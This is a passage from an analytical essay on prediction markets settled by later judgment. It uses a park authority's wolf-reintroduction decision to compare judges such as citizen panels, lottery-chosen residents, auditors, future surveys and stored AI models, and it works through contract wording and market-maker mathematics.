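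Kanwal and Tran therefore add a separate limit on influence. They compare the preferences expected at each date with those expected under a baseline, such as minimal intervention or, for an educational system, a human tutor. The gap at any date may not exceed a cap, and the sum of the gaps may not exceed a fixed budget. Suppose a school programme would move a pupil's liking for wolves from 5 out of 10 to 6, 7 and 8 over three years, and that without it her liking would stay at 5. The gaps of 1, 2 and 3 add up to 6, so the programme exceeds a budget of 5, no matter how strongly she later endorses it.

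The limit has weaknesses. A programme that taught her only true and relevant facts could violate it as badly as propaganda. The formula compares expected preferences, so it would also allow a programme that was equally likely to make her love wolves or hate them, because the two effects cancel out. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable where existing preferences reflect something harmful, such as addiction or discrimination.

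Stricter rules have the opposite fault of being too cautious. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining alignment for people whose preferences change, and found that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious. One cautious rule accepts a course of action only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every set of preferences the person might have. Kanwal and Tran point out that doing nothing always passes this test, so the rule would often recommend it.

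Repudiation markets are safest for choices that mostly don't change a person's values, such as vaccination or emergency surgery. When a choice will shape the person's values, the guardian should also seek the judgment of people whose values weren't shaped by that kind of choice. If adults who grew up in a sect approve of that upbringing, but adults who left or never joined are appalled, the low price of repudiation probably reflects successful indoctrination.

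### One member picked by lot

Abramowicz's normative markets use a judge from the group, so the decision is less likely to have shaped the judge's whole outlook. After trading, a lottery picks one person, who must hear detailed arguments and write a detailed explanation of the verdict. The sponsor can demand a lot of work because only one person has to do it. Traders forecast the average verdict of all the possible judges, so the price can represent the group even if the chosen judge is atypical.

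Abramowicz admitted that study does not make everyone wise ("an informed dolt is still a dolt"). He suggested drawing the judge from something like a judiciary, whose expert members are chosen by indirectly elected representatives. That would improve the worst verdicts, but the market price would then forecast what a professional class thinks. An authority that wants to know what residents would endorse should hesitate to choose judges this way.

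People who decline to serve can bias the result in a less visible way. Suppose 60 percent of residents would approve of the wolves after studying the case, but those who would approve are twice as likely to agree to serve. The chance that the judge approves is 0.6 × 2 / (0.6 × 2 + 0.4), or 75 percent. Traders will learn this and push the price up to 75 cents, and the authority will overestimate support by 15 percentage points. Paying judges well or making service compulsory, as with jury duty, would reduce the error. The authority can detect the bias by asking everyone on the list a few questions before the draw and checking whether those who refuse differ from those who accept.

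A single judge can also be lazy or have a hidden conflict of interest. Written reasons help, because a judge who never mentions a central fact of the case has probably not read the file. A better check is to give a few cases to two judges separately and see how often they disagree.

### A deliberating panel

A panel lets people correct one another's mistakes. Political scientists have studied panels of ordinary citizens for decades. James Fishkin devised the best-known format, the deliberative poll, in 1988. The organisers survey a random sample of people and send them balanced briefing papers. The participants then meet, usually for a weekend, to talk in moderated small groups and question experts. At the end, the organisers survey them again.

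Deliberation can change opinions substantially. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu, Diamond and colleagues, 2021) analysed a long weekend in 2019 at which more than 500 registered American voters discussed five national issues, while a control group answered the same surveys without deliberating. Among Republican participants, support for making undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the country legally fell from 79 to 40 percent. In eight earlier deliberative polls for Texas electricity companies, the average share of customers willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52 to 84 percent. A market that forecast an ordinary survey would have missed such changes, which judgment-settled markets are supposed to capture.

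There is less evidence about whether the changes last. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) found that, about a year later, the 2019 participants still differed from the control group in how they intended to vote and how they voted. The paper attributes this to a lasting rise in political engagement. A contract about a policy needs a narrower effect, that people keep the opinion they gave at the end of the weekend. The sponsor can check this by asking panel members the same question again six months later, away from the other members and the moderator.

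The sponsor also needs to know whether another panel with the same brief would have agreed. Mock juries come closest to testing this, because researchers can give many of them the same case. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000), in *Deliberating About Dollars*, used more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 members in total. Deliberation raised the juries' punitive awards above what their median member had favoured beforehand, and made the awards less predictable. When juries rated the severity of punishment on a scale instead of naming a sum, deliberation raised high ratings and lowered low ones. Deliberation therefore does not always bring separate groups closer together.

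The result of deliberation also depends on who takes part. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie had 63 people in Colorado discuss climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Groups from liberal Boulder became more liberal on all three, and groups from conservative Colorado Springs became more conservative. Members of each group agreed more with one another afterwards, but the two cities were further apart. Fishkin's participants, by contrast, came from across the country, worked with moderators and read balanced material, which may be why their parties moved towards each other. A panel of sheep farmers and a panel of birdwatchers could likewise deliberate sincerely about wolves and end up further apart.

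Citizens' assemblies take longer than deliberative polls and usually end with a recommendation. Two Canadian provinces ran similar ones. In 2004, after most of a year's work, British Columbia's 160-member assembly voted 146 to 7 for the single transferable vote, in which voters rank candidates. In 2007, Ontario's 103-member assembly considered much the same question and voted 94 to 8 for a mixed-member system, in which voters choose both a local candidate and a party. Both assemblies rejected the existing system, but they chose different replacements. This is only one pair of assemblies, and they came from different provinces, but it suggests that the choice of panel will matter less for a contract on a broad question, such as whether to change course, than for one on the exact remedy.

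Neither province's voters passed their assembly's proposal. In British Columbia, 58 percent supported the new system in 2005, just short of the 60 percent required, and only 39 percent did in a second referendum in 2009. In Ontario, 37 percent supported the assembly's choice. Ireland's assembly on abortion matched its public much better. In 2017, 64 percent of its voting members supported allowing abortion for any reason, at least early in pregnancy, and in 2018, 66 percent of voters voted to repeal the constitutional ban.

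A gap between the panel's view and the public's is hard to interpret. The panel may have learned something that voters did not, or months with electoral-reform experts may have turned its members into enthusiasts. One way to find out is to convene a second panel with different experts and a different chair. If it reaches the same verdict, the experts' enthusiasm is a less likely explanation.

### Expert auditors

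Some verdicts depend mostly on facts that ordinary people would struggle to establish. Abramowicz's 2004 proposal used a later cost-benefit analysis for this reason. Auditors can inspect accounts and estimate what would have happened without the policy. They also work faster than an assembly and have professional reputations to protect.

Commercial prediction markets already use human judges for simpler questions. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) describes how staff at the American exchange Kalshi check outcomes against official sources named in advance and send ambiguous cases to a review committee. This is quick and makes it clear who is responsible, but traders have to trust one company.

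Experts disagree more than their reports suggest, because each report usually gives one team's answer. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams of researchers the same football records and asked whether referees were more likely to send off dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect, and the 29 estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players to almost three times the odds. Each team had made defensible choices about statistical methods and what to adjust for. An auditor of the wolf programme would face similar choices, such as how many of the missing sheep to attribute to wolves.

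Auditors also have to value things that have no market price. Suppose the wolves cost farmers $400,000 a year in lost sheep and extra fencing, and the auditor values the pleasure of additional visitors at $500,000, so the programme passes. If the auditor had valued each visit a quarter lower, the benefit would have been $375,000 and the programme would have failed. The residents might have strong views about which figure is right, but nobody would have asked them. An authority can expose this problem by commissioning two separate audits and requiring each to show which valuations would reverse its conclusion. If the verdict depends on how much a visitor's pleasure is worth, the residents should decide it.

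### The public of a later decade

Another way to keep experts from imposing their values is to ask the whole public years later. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, suggested a yearly survey about policies from ten, twenty and thirty years earlier. It would ask whether each policy had been a mistake, or whether the country had done too much or too little about an issue. A sponsor would subsidise markets on the results of all future surveys. Critics of a policy could then point out that, according to the market, people in twenty years will probably regret it. Christiano thought a philanthropist could fund this with a few million dollars. The sponsor could start with the surveys alone, add a market on the next year's survey, and then add markets on surveys further in the future.

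One reader objected that people might answer dishonestly to move the markets that influence current policy. For example, someone in 2045 who wants higher carbon taxes has a reason to say that the government did too little about climate change in 2020, even if they don't believe it. Christiano replied that this matters less for broad questions, since people who want more of something now usually also think there was too little of it before. But he acknowledged that a country may do too little at first and then overcorrect. The survey would then be misleading about the early policy in the kind of case where hindsight should be most useful.

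Another reader pointed out that most respondents will not have spent enough time to judge an old policy. A survey of the future public would therefore be a poor measure of what people would think after looking into the matter, though it could measure the values of 2045 well. Its results would also depend on wording. Kanwal and Tran cite the classic experiments in which people liked a medical treatment better when told its survival rate rather than its death rate. Giving half the sample a different wording would show how much the wording affects the result.

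The philosopher Tyler John, in *Empowering Future People by Empowering the Young?*, proposes citizens' assemblies of young people that would hold governments to account for past policies. Such an assembly could judge the old policies in place of Christiano's survey. Its members would know more than survey respondents, and most would live with the consequences for decades, though they would not remember the original decision.

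The economist Alex Tabarrok proposed letting later people influence the goals of policy as well as have a say on past decisions. Under futarchy, a government adopts policies that market traders expect to raise some official measure of welfare. Tabarrok observed that this assumes we know what future people will care about, and suggested that the measure include a prediction of how they will define welfare. Hanson turned this into a formula in *Who/What Should Get Votes?*. Official welfare could give 2 percent of the weight to welfare over the next year and 98 percent to welfare as people will define it a year from now. Next year's definition could take the same form, and so on.

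If nobody changes the formula, the first ten years get about 18 percent of the total weight, and the years after year 34 get half. But each generation can change the formula, including the weights. Suppose people in year five redefine welfare as only their own consumption that year. Year five's definition determines 0.98 to the fifth power, or 90 percent, of today's measure, so one selfish or badly governed year could control almost all of it, and traders who saw this coming would price it in now. Letting future people correct our values also lets them corrupt the measure. A cap on how much any single year can change the definition would reduce this danger.

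Hanson noted that the same device could include those who can't answer surveys. The measure could give weight to preferences that people expressed before they died, or to what animals would say if later technology let them talk. The wolves and sheep have a good deal at stake in the park authority's decision, but all the available judges are human. A survey of the 2045 public about animal welfare would be easier to arrange than asking the animals, but it would reveal only what people then believe about animals' interests.

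### An AI model stored in advance

An AI model can read every page of evidence at little cost. The forecasting researcher Ozzie Gooen published an early exploration of using AI to settle forecasting questions in January 2025. If the sponsor stores a copy of the model and its exact instructions on the day trading opens, the model's values cannot drift before the verdict, and traders can give it imaginary evidence to see what it would decide. The venture firm a16z crypto, which invests in the field, argues that traders need to know exactly how a judge will work before they bet, and that human voters with bets of their own do not look neutral.

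The tests so far concern questions of fact. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that wrote 1,499 questions about future events and settled them some months later with about 95 percent accuracy. The researchers' company, FutureSearch, reported that the agents had most trouble confirming that something had not happened, because an obscure event may not appear in search results. The choice of model also mattered. Claude Opus 4.5 looked up archived web pages to verify data, while Gemini 3 Pro tended to rely on the snippets in search results.

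Kota tested whether several models do better than one. Three fairly small or old models read the same search results for 1,189 Kalshi questions that had already closed. The best single model agreed with Kalshi's official outcome 82.4 percent of the time, and a vote weighted by the models' confidence agreed 83.4 percent of the time. If three judges as good as the best one had made independent errors, a simple majority would have been right about 92 percent of the time. The models mostly failed on the same questions, so voting raised accuracy by only one percentage point. When the models read one another's answers and could revise their own, accuracy fell to about 76 percent, lower than any of them achieved alone, because confident models with wrong answers persuaded those with right ones.

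Disagreement among the models was still a useful warning of possible error. On the 47 percent of questions where all the models agreed with high confidence, they were right 97.9 percent of the time, which implies about 71 percent accuracy on the rest. Kota proposes settling the easy questions automatically and sending the others to people. But most of the questions worth asking in a judgment-settled market are likely to be in the second group.

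Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, asked five language models to settle 259 Polymarket markets, all of them disputed. When traders on Polymarket dispute an outcome, holders of a digital token called UMA vote on it, and those who stake more have more say. In one dispute, over $200 million of trading depended on whether the jacket President Zelensky wore to a NATO summit was part of a suit. The vote was that it wasn't, and many traders were furious. Using only information from before each vote, the best model matched the result 89.6 percent of the time and the worst 71.4 percent. A model could match the vote and still be wrong, especially since some token holders may have had money on the result.

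Whether a jacket counts as a suit is about as close as these tests come to a question of judgment. None of them shows that a model would reach the same verdict on wolves as residents would after full hearings. Newer models will presumably make fewer factual errors, but there is no answer key for values. The sponsor would have to create one by running real panels on a random sample of questions, then compare the model's verdicts with theirs. The comparison would have to include questions on which the panels changed their minds, because a model that had only learned the opinions people hold before deliberating would do well on the others.

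A model stored in 2026 will judge evidence from 2031 using the assumptions of 2026, including any that everyone has since recognised as mistakes. People who hold a copy can also try thousands of versions of a submission until one reliably produces the verdict they want, which nobody can do with a jury. The sponsor can check for this weakness by having the model judge several paraphrases of the same evidence. If the verdict changes with the phrasing, the model is not reliable enough to settle the contract.

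### How long to wait

For any of these judges except a stored model, the delay changes what the verdict measures. Residents near the park may have seen no wolves after one year, but after five they will know roughly how many sheep the wolves kill. A longer wait also makes it harder to select judges who will give a desired verdict. Abramowicz suggested delaying some verdicts by about a decade, so that it would not matter if the available judges leaned one way at any particular time.

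But the residents change while the evidence comes in. If 3 percent leave each year and newcomers replace them, about 14 percent of residents in year five, and 46 percent in year twenty, will have arrived since the decision. Some will have come because they like wolves. The residents who stay change too. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their original preference was weak or uncertain. People also tend to persist with a failing project because of what they have already invested in it. Residents who had no strong opinion about wolves may therefore drift towards approval simply because the wolves are there.

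The authority can partly separate learning from drift by comparing park residents with people in a similar valley that has no wolves. Suppose that in year five, 70 percent of residents approve of the reintroduction, compared with 45 percent of people in the other valley. The authority then gives a sample from the other valley the same hearings, and their approval rises to 65 percent. Most of the gap apparently came from information that anyone could learn from testimony. The last five points might come from habit or from something people learn only by living near wolves, and no survey can easily tell these apart. If approval in the sample had stayed at 45 percent after the hearings, the authority would have had much more reason to suspect that residents had merely got used to the wolves.

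It can also ask park residents each year about a few unrelated old decisions, such as building a bypass in the 1990s. If they judge every past decision more favorably each year, some of their approval for wolves is probably general leniency.

### A judge for the wolves

The ratings in the table are rough and assume a competent sponsor. "Capture" means how easily an interested party could get the verdict it wants.

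| Judge | Cost of a verdict | Information | Representativeness | Drift before the verdict | Ease of capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later self | Low | Knows the results at first hand | Speaks for one person | Severe if the choice forms the person | Easy for whoever controls the person's surroundings |
| One member picked by lot | Low to moderate | Good if the person does the work | Good for the price, poor for a single verdict | Moderate | Hard before the draw, easy after it |
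| Deliberating panel | High | Good, but depends on the witnesses | Good if few people decline | Moderate | Mainly through the choice of witnesses and chair |
| Expert auditors | Moderate to high | Best on facts | Poor on values | Low to moderate | Easy if the profession is small or the sponsor picks the auditor |
| Future public | Low per question | Poor | Good for people alive then | Greatest over decades | Hard to bribe, easy to campaign at |
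| Stored AI model | Very low | Wide reading, but can accept bad evidence | Unknown until compared with panels | None | Easy for anyone who can rehearse against a copy |

The best judge for the wolf contract is probably two or three separate panels of residents, each with its own chair and its own order of witnesses. Auditors would give every panel the same account of sheep losses and visitor numbers but would not vote. An AI model could check that account against the claims farmers have filed.

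The authority should draw the panels from a list of every adult who lived there on the day of the decision, and should track down those who have left. The panels could then include a farmer who sold up in year three because of the wolves, but not newcomers who moved in for them. The list would leave out residents who were children at the time, but a survey in year ten could include them and would also show whether the verdict had lasted.

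Farmers need separate treatment because there are so few of them. If they make up 3 percent of residents, a panel of 25 drawn by lot has a 47 percent chance of including none. Reserving three seats for them would guarantee that they were represented, but it would give each farmer about four times the voting weight of a commuter. The authority could instead draw all the seats by lot and require every panel to hear several farmers as witnesses, including at least one who has lost animals and one who has left.

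## Writing the contract and running the market

Several panels of residents may be worth their cost for a question as contentious as the wolves. But the park authority also decides where to put car parks, which paths to close at lambing time and how many deer to cull, and it cannot hold days of hearings on each. Abramowicz designed normative markets for groups in this position.

### The five steps

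His procedure runs in this order.

1. The sponsor opens a subsidised market on what a judge would decide. The market is conditional: trades count only if a lottery later selects the question for judgment.
2. When trading closes, the group adopts the market's forecast as its decision. In a milder version, the forecast is only a recommendation.
3. The sponsor draws a random number between 0 and 1. If it is above 0.10, as it will be nine times in ten, the sponsor returns everyone's money and the matter ends there.
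4. Otherwise the sponsor picks a member of the group at random, who studies the case and eventually announces a verdict.
5. The sponsor pays the traders according to that verdict.

The refund in the third step has to undo every trade, so no profit is final until the draw. Someone who bought a contract at 50 cents and sold it at 70, for example, gives up the 20-cent profit, and the person who bought it from her gets the full 70 cents back.

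Abramowicz argues that one foolish judge does no harm, because traders forecast the average of all the possible judges. This depends on the judge's identity staying unknown until trading closes. If the name leaks, the price becomes a forecast of one person's opinion, and any foolishness in that opinion directly affects the decision. The argument also depends on the judge having no money at stake. A resident who holds 1,000 yes contracts and is then picked by lottery as the judge can collect $1,000 by saying yes. The sponsor could ban all potential judges from trading, but that would exclude the local people who know most, so it is probably better to draw again whenever the lottery picks someone who holds contracts.

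The effect of one unreasonable judge also depends on whether the answer is yes-or-no or a number. In a yes-or-no market with a hundred possible judges, one such judge can shift the price by at most a cent. But suppose the question is how much to pay farmers for each lost sheep, and 99 of the possible judges would say $200 while the hundredth would say $50,000. The average is $698, so even a perfectly accurate market would produce a payment more than three times what almost all the judges think is right. Sponsors who ask for a number should set a maximum in advance.

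Finally, traders must be able to withstand losses from bad luck. A trader who correctly predicts what most residents would conclude can still lose everything on one eccentric verdict. Luck mostly evens out over fifty questions but not over one, which is a good reason to prefer a panel for a one-off contract like the one on wolves.

### What the contract pays on

A usable text for the wolf contract might read like this:

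> This contract pays $1 multiplied by the share of panel members who answer yes to the question: "Given what the park authority could have known on 1 March 2027, was it right to release wolves?" The county clerk will draw 25 panel members by lot from the adults who lived in the district on that date. They will vote in secret by 30 June 2032, after at least four days of hearings. An abstention counts as half a yes. If fewer than 20 members vote, or if the authority has released no wolves by the end of 2028, the authority will cancel all trades and return the money.

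Even routine clauses, such as the rule for abstentions, affect the price. Suppose traders expect 60 percent of the panel to say yes, 20 percent to say no and 20 percent to abstain. The contract is worth 70 cents as written. It would be worth 75 cents if the authority ignored abstentions, and 60 cents if it counted them as no. Someone who saw only the prices would think they reflected three different states of opinion.

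The biggest choice is whether to pay on one person's answer, on the majority's, or on the share who say yes. Suppose 60 percent of residents would say yes after studying the case, and traders know it. A contract that pays a dollar if one randomly chosen resident says yes is worth 60 cents. A contract that pays a dollar if the majority of a random 25-person panel says yes is worth about 85 cents, because such a panel will contain at least 13 yes votes about 85 percent of the time. A contract that pays the panel's yes share of a dollar is also worth 60 cents, but its payout will usually be between 50 and 70 cents, while the contract on one resident pays either a dollar or nothing.

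How the contract settles affects the risk to a trader who has done some research. Suppose she learns that true support is 70 percent and buys at 60 cents. She expects to gain 10 cents a contract whether it settles on one resident's decision or pays the yes share. If one resident decides, she loses her whole stake 30 percent of the time. If the contract pays the yes share, she loses money only about 10 percent of the time, and usually not much.

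The 85-cent figure assumes that panel members decide independently, and people who have spent four days together may not. If discussion always led to a unanimous vote, with a 60 percent chance of a yes, all three contracts would be worth 60 cents. The sponsor can find out how much members sway one another by looking at how past panels split.

One judge suits a sponsor with many small questions, since each verdict takes only one person's time and the price still estimates average support. A majority contract suits an authority that needs to know whether the public would back it, perhaps because it will have to win a referendum. But a majority contract is poor for comparing popular options, because its price is already about 98 cents when support is 70 percent and can hardly go higher. The yes share is best for comparing options or learning how strongly residents lean, if the sponsor can afford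 the panel.

The price of a majority contract also depends on how sure traders are about what people will think. Suppose traders believe that support after the hearings is equally likely to be 40 percent or 80 percent. The one-judge and yes-share contracts are still worth 60 cents, but the majority contract falls from 85 to 58 cents. An authority that ran both a majority contract and a yes-share contract could therefore tell whether traders confidently expect modest support or are unsure whether support will be low or high.

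### A market maker for a dull question

Hardly anyone will offer to trade on a footpath closure, so the sponsor needs an automated market maker. The usual choice is the logarithmic market scoring rule, which Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, recommends partly because a bet on one event given another leaves the second event's probability unchanged. For a yes-or-no question the program keeps track of one quantity,

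C = b ln(e^(q1/b) + e^(q2/b)),

where q1 is the number of yes contracts it has sold, q2 is the number of no contracts, and b is a sum of money that the sponsor chooses. A trader who wants to buy contracts pays whatever the purchase adds to C. The current price of a yes contract is e^(q1/b) / (e^(q1/b) + e^(q2/b)), which is 50 cents before anyone has traded.

With b = $10,000, a trader who thinks the chance of a yes is 70 percent can buy yes contracts until the price reaches 70 cents. That takes 8,473 contracts and costs $5,108, or about 60 cents each, because the price rises as she buys. If the verdict is yes, she collects $8,473 and makes $3,365. If it is no, she loses the $5,108. If she is right about the 70 percent, her expected profit is 0.7 × $3,365 − 0.3 × $5,108, or about $823.

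Her profit also equals b times the logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual outcome, minus b times the logarithm of the probability the market gave it before she traded. Each trader in effect takes over the last forecast, pays off the person who made it and gets paid for the new one. The payments in between cancel, so the sponsor's loss depends only on the first and last forecasts, not on the number of traders. If the price starts at 50 cents, the sponsor can lose at most b ln 2, which is $6,931 here. It loses that much if traders move the price all the way to the right answer.

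Hanson shows that a sponsor minimizes its expected cost by setting the opening price to match its own belief. If the authority thinks a yes is 90 percent likely and opens at 90 cents, the most it should expect to pay falls from $6,931 to $3,251. But its worst-case loss rises to $23,026, which it would pay if the verdict is no and traders predicted it.

Nobody can calculate the right b from first principles, because it depends on how much it costs people to study the question. In a chapter of Hahn and Tetlock's *Information Markets* (2006), Abramowicz suggests auctioning the right to make the first forecast and allowing negative bids. If the lowest fee anyone will accept for studying the question is $2,000, the sponsor knows roughly what the information costs and can decide whether the footpath question is worth that much.

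### Judging one question in ten

The third of Abramowicz's steps, the random audit, saves most of the money. If each full hearing costs $40,000, judging a hundred questions would cost $4 million, while judging ten of them would cost $400,000. *Random Selection for Scaling Standards* (Abramowicz, 2021) applies random selection to law more widely. Legislatures often want people to be judged case by case but cannot afford millions of hearings, so they write detailed rules that cover some people they shouldn't and miss some they should. Hearing a few cases chosen at random can keep the case-by-case standard affordable.

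The audit also lowers traders' expected profit. The trader who expected $823 now gets her money back nine times in ten, so she expects only $82 and may decide that the research isn't worth doing. Raising b tenfold, to $100,000, restores her expected profit, because she then earns ten times as much when the lottery picks the question.

| b | Questions judged | Expected profit for moving the price from 0.5 to 0.7 | Stake needed | Sponsor's average loss if traders always find the answer |
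|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | All | $823 | $5,108 | $6,931 |
| $10,000 | One in ten | $82 | $5,108 | $693 |
| $100,000 | One in ten | $823 | $51,083 | $6,931 |

The sponsor's expected subsidy is the same in the first and last rows, but the trader has to put up $51,083 instead of $5,108. She has a 90 percent chance of getting that money back with no gain or loss, a 7 percent chance of winning $33,647 and a 3 percent chance of losing the full $51,083. Few private individuals would accept that gamble over a footpath. A larger b also reduces the influence of people with less money. With $1,000, a trader can move the price from 50 to nearly 55 cents when b is $10,000, but only to 50.5 cents when b is $100,000.

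A third party could reduce the stake by selling claims that pay $1 only if the lottery picks the question. With one question in ten picked, each claim should cost about 10 cents, so $5,108 would buy enough to serve as collateral for the whole trade. The trader's expected profit is still $823, but she now loses the $5,108 whenever the lottery doesn't pick the question. The arrangement therefore suits firms that trade on hundreds of questions and can wait for their gains and losses to average out.

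Abramowicz holds the draw as soon as the group has its forecast, so only traders on the selected questions have capital tied up until the verdict. Drawing exactly ten questions from each hundred is also safer for the sponsor than drawing for each question separately, which might pick fifteen, because it caps the total subsidy at ten times $69,315.

Ten verdicts are enough to give traders a reason to trade on what they believe, but too few for the sponsor to judge well how accurate the prices are. Even if contracts priced at 60 cents pay off 60 percent of the time in the long run, it would be normal for only four in a set of ten to pay off, or for eight to. To check its market, the sponsor will need to pool verdicts over several years.

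### Sixteen films and one judge

Kleros, a company that runs online arbitration with randomly chosen jurors, tried the scheme with real money in March and April 2026. Traders bet on how its technical chief, Clément Lesaege, would rate 16 films. Kleros' *16 Movies, 1 Judge, and a Prediction Market* describes contracts that paid one cent for each percentile point, so a film he liked better than 76 percent of those he had rated would pay 76 cents. He watched only five of the films, and Kleros cancelled the bets on the other eleven. Its guide for traders, *Movie Score Predictions*, advised them to bet on every film if they wanted to be sure of winning or losing something.

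The prices were poor forecasts. According to Kleros' *What the First Foresight Experiment Taught Us About Predicting Clément's Movie Taste* (2026), 113 people traded, and the closing prices missed Clément's ratings by 32 points on average. A forecast of 50 for every film would have missed by 22, and a chatbot with access to his viewing history missed by 19. The prices did beat the average user score on the film site where he keeps his ratings, which missed by 38, and Kleros took some comfort from that.

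The question's wording was part of the problem. Lesaege is more likely to remember and rate films that he liked, so the films he has rated are better on average than all the films he has seen, and a decent film can land in the bottom third of his ratings. Kleros thinks the prices would have been closer if the question had compared each film with every film he had seen.

The choice of films to judge probably did more damage. Lesaege watched the three films with the highest prices, one chosen at random and one he chose himself. The market had overestimated the top three, *12 Angry Men*, *Alien* and *Bacurau*, by 44, 47 and 37 points. Some overestimation was likely because the highest of 16 imperfect estimates tend to be too high. The market also overestimated the randomly chosen film, *Judge Dredd*, by 17 points, and underestimated his own choice, *Demolition Man*, by 15. Five films are too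 few to separate the causes of these errors.

The rule also gave traders lopsided incentives. Someone who thought the favourite was overpriced could bet against it and be sure of a verdict. Someone who thought a film at the bottom of the list deserved 50 and not 30 would see a verdict only if the film rose into the top three, won the lottery or was chosen by Lesaege. Traders therefore had little reason to correct prices that were too low. For the second round, Lesaege chose all the candidates himself, which makes them a better match for what he would watch anyway, but only picking every film by lot would fix the incentives. Kleros ran its lottery well, using a number from a public blockchain that nobody at the company could have chosen.

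Some sponsors have good reasons to judge certain questions more often than others. *Deep Funding*, a scheme for dividing grants among open-source software projects, has juries check the markets whose prices swing most, or those where somebody pays for a check. This directs the jury's time to real disputes, although people may pay for a check only when they expect a verdict they like. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* describes the first use of the scheme to hand out money, about $350,000. A sponsor can concentrate on disputes and still reward all research equally if it announces each question's chance of selection and adjusts b to match. If it judges half of the disputed questions and one in twenty of the others, b should be $20,000 for the disputed questions and $200,000 for the others.

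### Getting traders to give their reasons

A price of 64 cents doesn't show the park authority why traders expect residents to approve. Abramowicz's chapter in Hahn and Tetlock's book gives three reasons for wanting to know. Traders who can't see one another's arguments may count the same argument twice or leave it out. They may also waste money by each paying to discover the same fact. The arguments can also be useful in themselves. Abramowicz imagines a market on small-claims cases in which traders' explanations would serve the same purpose as a law clerk's memos.

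Traders often have good reasons to keep their evidence and arguments to themselves. A trader who has found a survey of wolf kills might buy at 50 cents, wait for someone who hasn't seen it to push the price back down, and buy again. The trader couldn't keep doing this after publishing the survey. Writing out an argument also takes time. Even if the argument raises the price, a trader in a small market may struggle to find a buyer, because people suspect that anyone who wants to sell knows something they don't.

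His solution, the deliberative market, pays traders according to how far they persuade one another. Each forecast has a measurement point, say a week later. A trader who moves the forecast from p0 to p1 earns |p0 − m| − |p1 − m| points, where m is the forecast at the measurement point. Suppose she raises it from 10 to 20. If it has reached 30 a week later, she earns 20 − 10 = 10 points. If it has dropped back to 10, she loses 10. The sponsor converts points into money at the end, and traders with negative totals have to pay. To tie the forecasts to the verdict, a short second market pays traders according to the verdict and supplies m for the last traders in the first.

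This rule rewards traders for showing good evidence. Suppose a trader raises the forecast from 40 to 70, and the next trader's evidence points to 40. If she proves that her evidence is twice as precise as his, he should give it twice the weight and settle on 60, which earns her 20 − 10 = 10 points. If she shows him nothing and he assumes that her evidence is no better than his, he will settle on 55, and she earns 15 − 15 = 0. Traders with strong evidence therefore publish it, and the others can infer that a trader who shows nothing has weak evidence or is bluffing.

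In a January 2008 blog post, *Deliberation in Prediction Markets*, Hanson objected that traders in Abramowicz's model publish their information because of a restriction on trading, not because of the new design. In any market, a trader with a fact that others can check may either publish it and cash out or keep it private and trade again. If the rules made everyone cash out soon after their first trade and never return, traders would publish in an ordinary market too. Abramowicz's model imposed that restriction only on the deliberative market. The model also requires that each trader have only one piece of information and no way to share it privately with partners, and Hanson thought both conditions were usually unrealistic.

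In *Deliberative Prediction Markets*, Abramowicz answered that people whose pay depends on persuading others have an extra incentive to publish even when those conditions fail. His best example is a trader who discovers two facts whose effects on the forecast cancel out, such as that wolves kill more sheep than people think and that farmers mind less than people think. In an ordinary market she has no reason to trade, so others learn neither fact. In a deliberative market she can publish the first, profit when the forecast falls, then publish the second and profit when it recovers.

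The two of them came close to agreeing in the comments. Abramowicz accepted that a rule forcing traders to cash out could also get them to publish, but pointed out that it fits badly with a market scoring rule. If a trader moves the price from 50 to 30 and convinces everyone that 30 is right, she can cash out only by trading with the program until the price is back at 50, which earns her nothing and leaves the price wrong.

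Hanson seems right about where the incentive comes from, and Abramowicz seems right that his formula is a practical way to supply it in a small market. Neither tested the idea on real traders. The clearest danger, which Abramowicz's chapter acknowledges, is that a trader can profit from a false story if others still believe it at the measurement point. Buyers who are confident about the eventual verdict but doubt that they can convince anyone within a week will also stay away. The park authority could limit both problems by paying half the subsidy through a deliberative market and half through an ordinary one, and by choosing the measurement points at random so that nobody can time a rumour to match them.

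A newer proposal, *Evidence Markets* (2026), pays for evidence directly. It modifies the logarithmic rule so that traders can submit evidence with or without a forecast, and they earn more the more their evidence adds to the quality of what the market already has. A flat bounty would pay as much for a useless example as for a decisive one. *Markets That Explain Themselves*, by Gensyn, the company behind the idea, gives the example of a litigator who never bets. She submits a contract clause that one AI model misreads and another reads correctly, and gets paid for helping to show which model is better. Evidence earns most when the market is evenly split, and the sponsor's loss still has a fixed limit.

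The difficulty for judgment-settled markets is that the sponsor has to specify in advance how to measure quality. This is easy with test questions for AI models, since a good question is one that some models get right and others get wrong, but there is no such formula for testimony about wolves. The authority could instead set aside a fixed sum and have the panel divide it, after the verdict, among the submissions its members found most useful. That would reward submissions for changing minds, even through rhetoric, so the panel should see a rebuttal of each one before it votes on how to divide the money.

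### Moderating a forum

Markets on the smallest questions have the most trouble attracting attention, since few people will spend an afternoon on a disputed parking fine for the chance of winning three dollars. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argued in *From prediction markets to info finance* (2024, reposted on Coinlive) that AI traders change this, because they can produce fairly good information even in markets with $10 of trading. Internet moderation was one of the first uses people worked out in detail. A large forum gets far more comments than a trusted moderator can read, and each comment matters very little.

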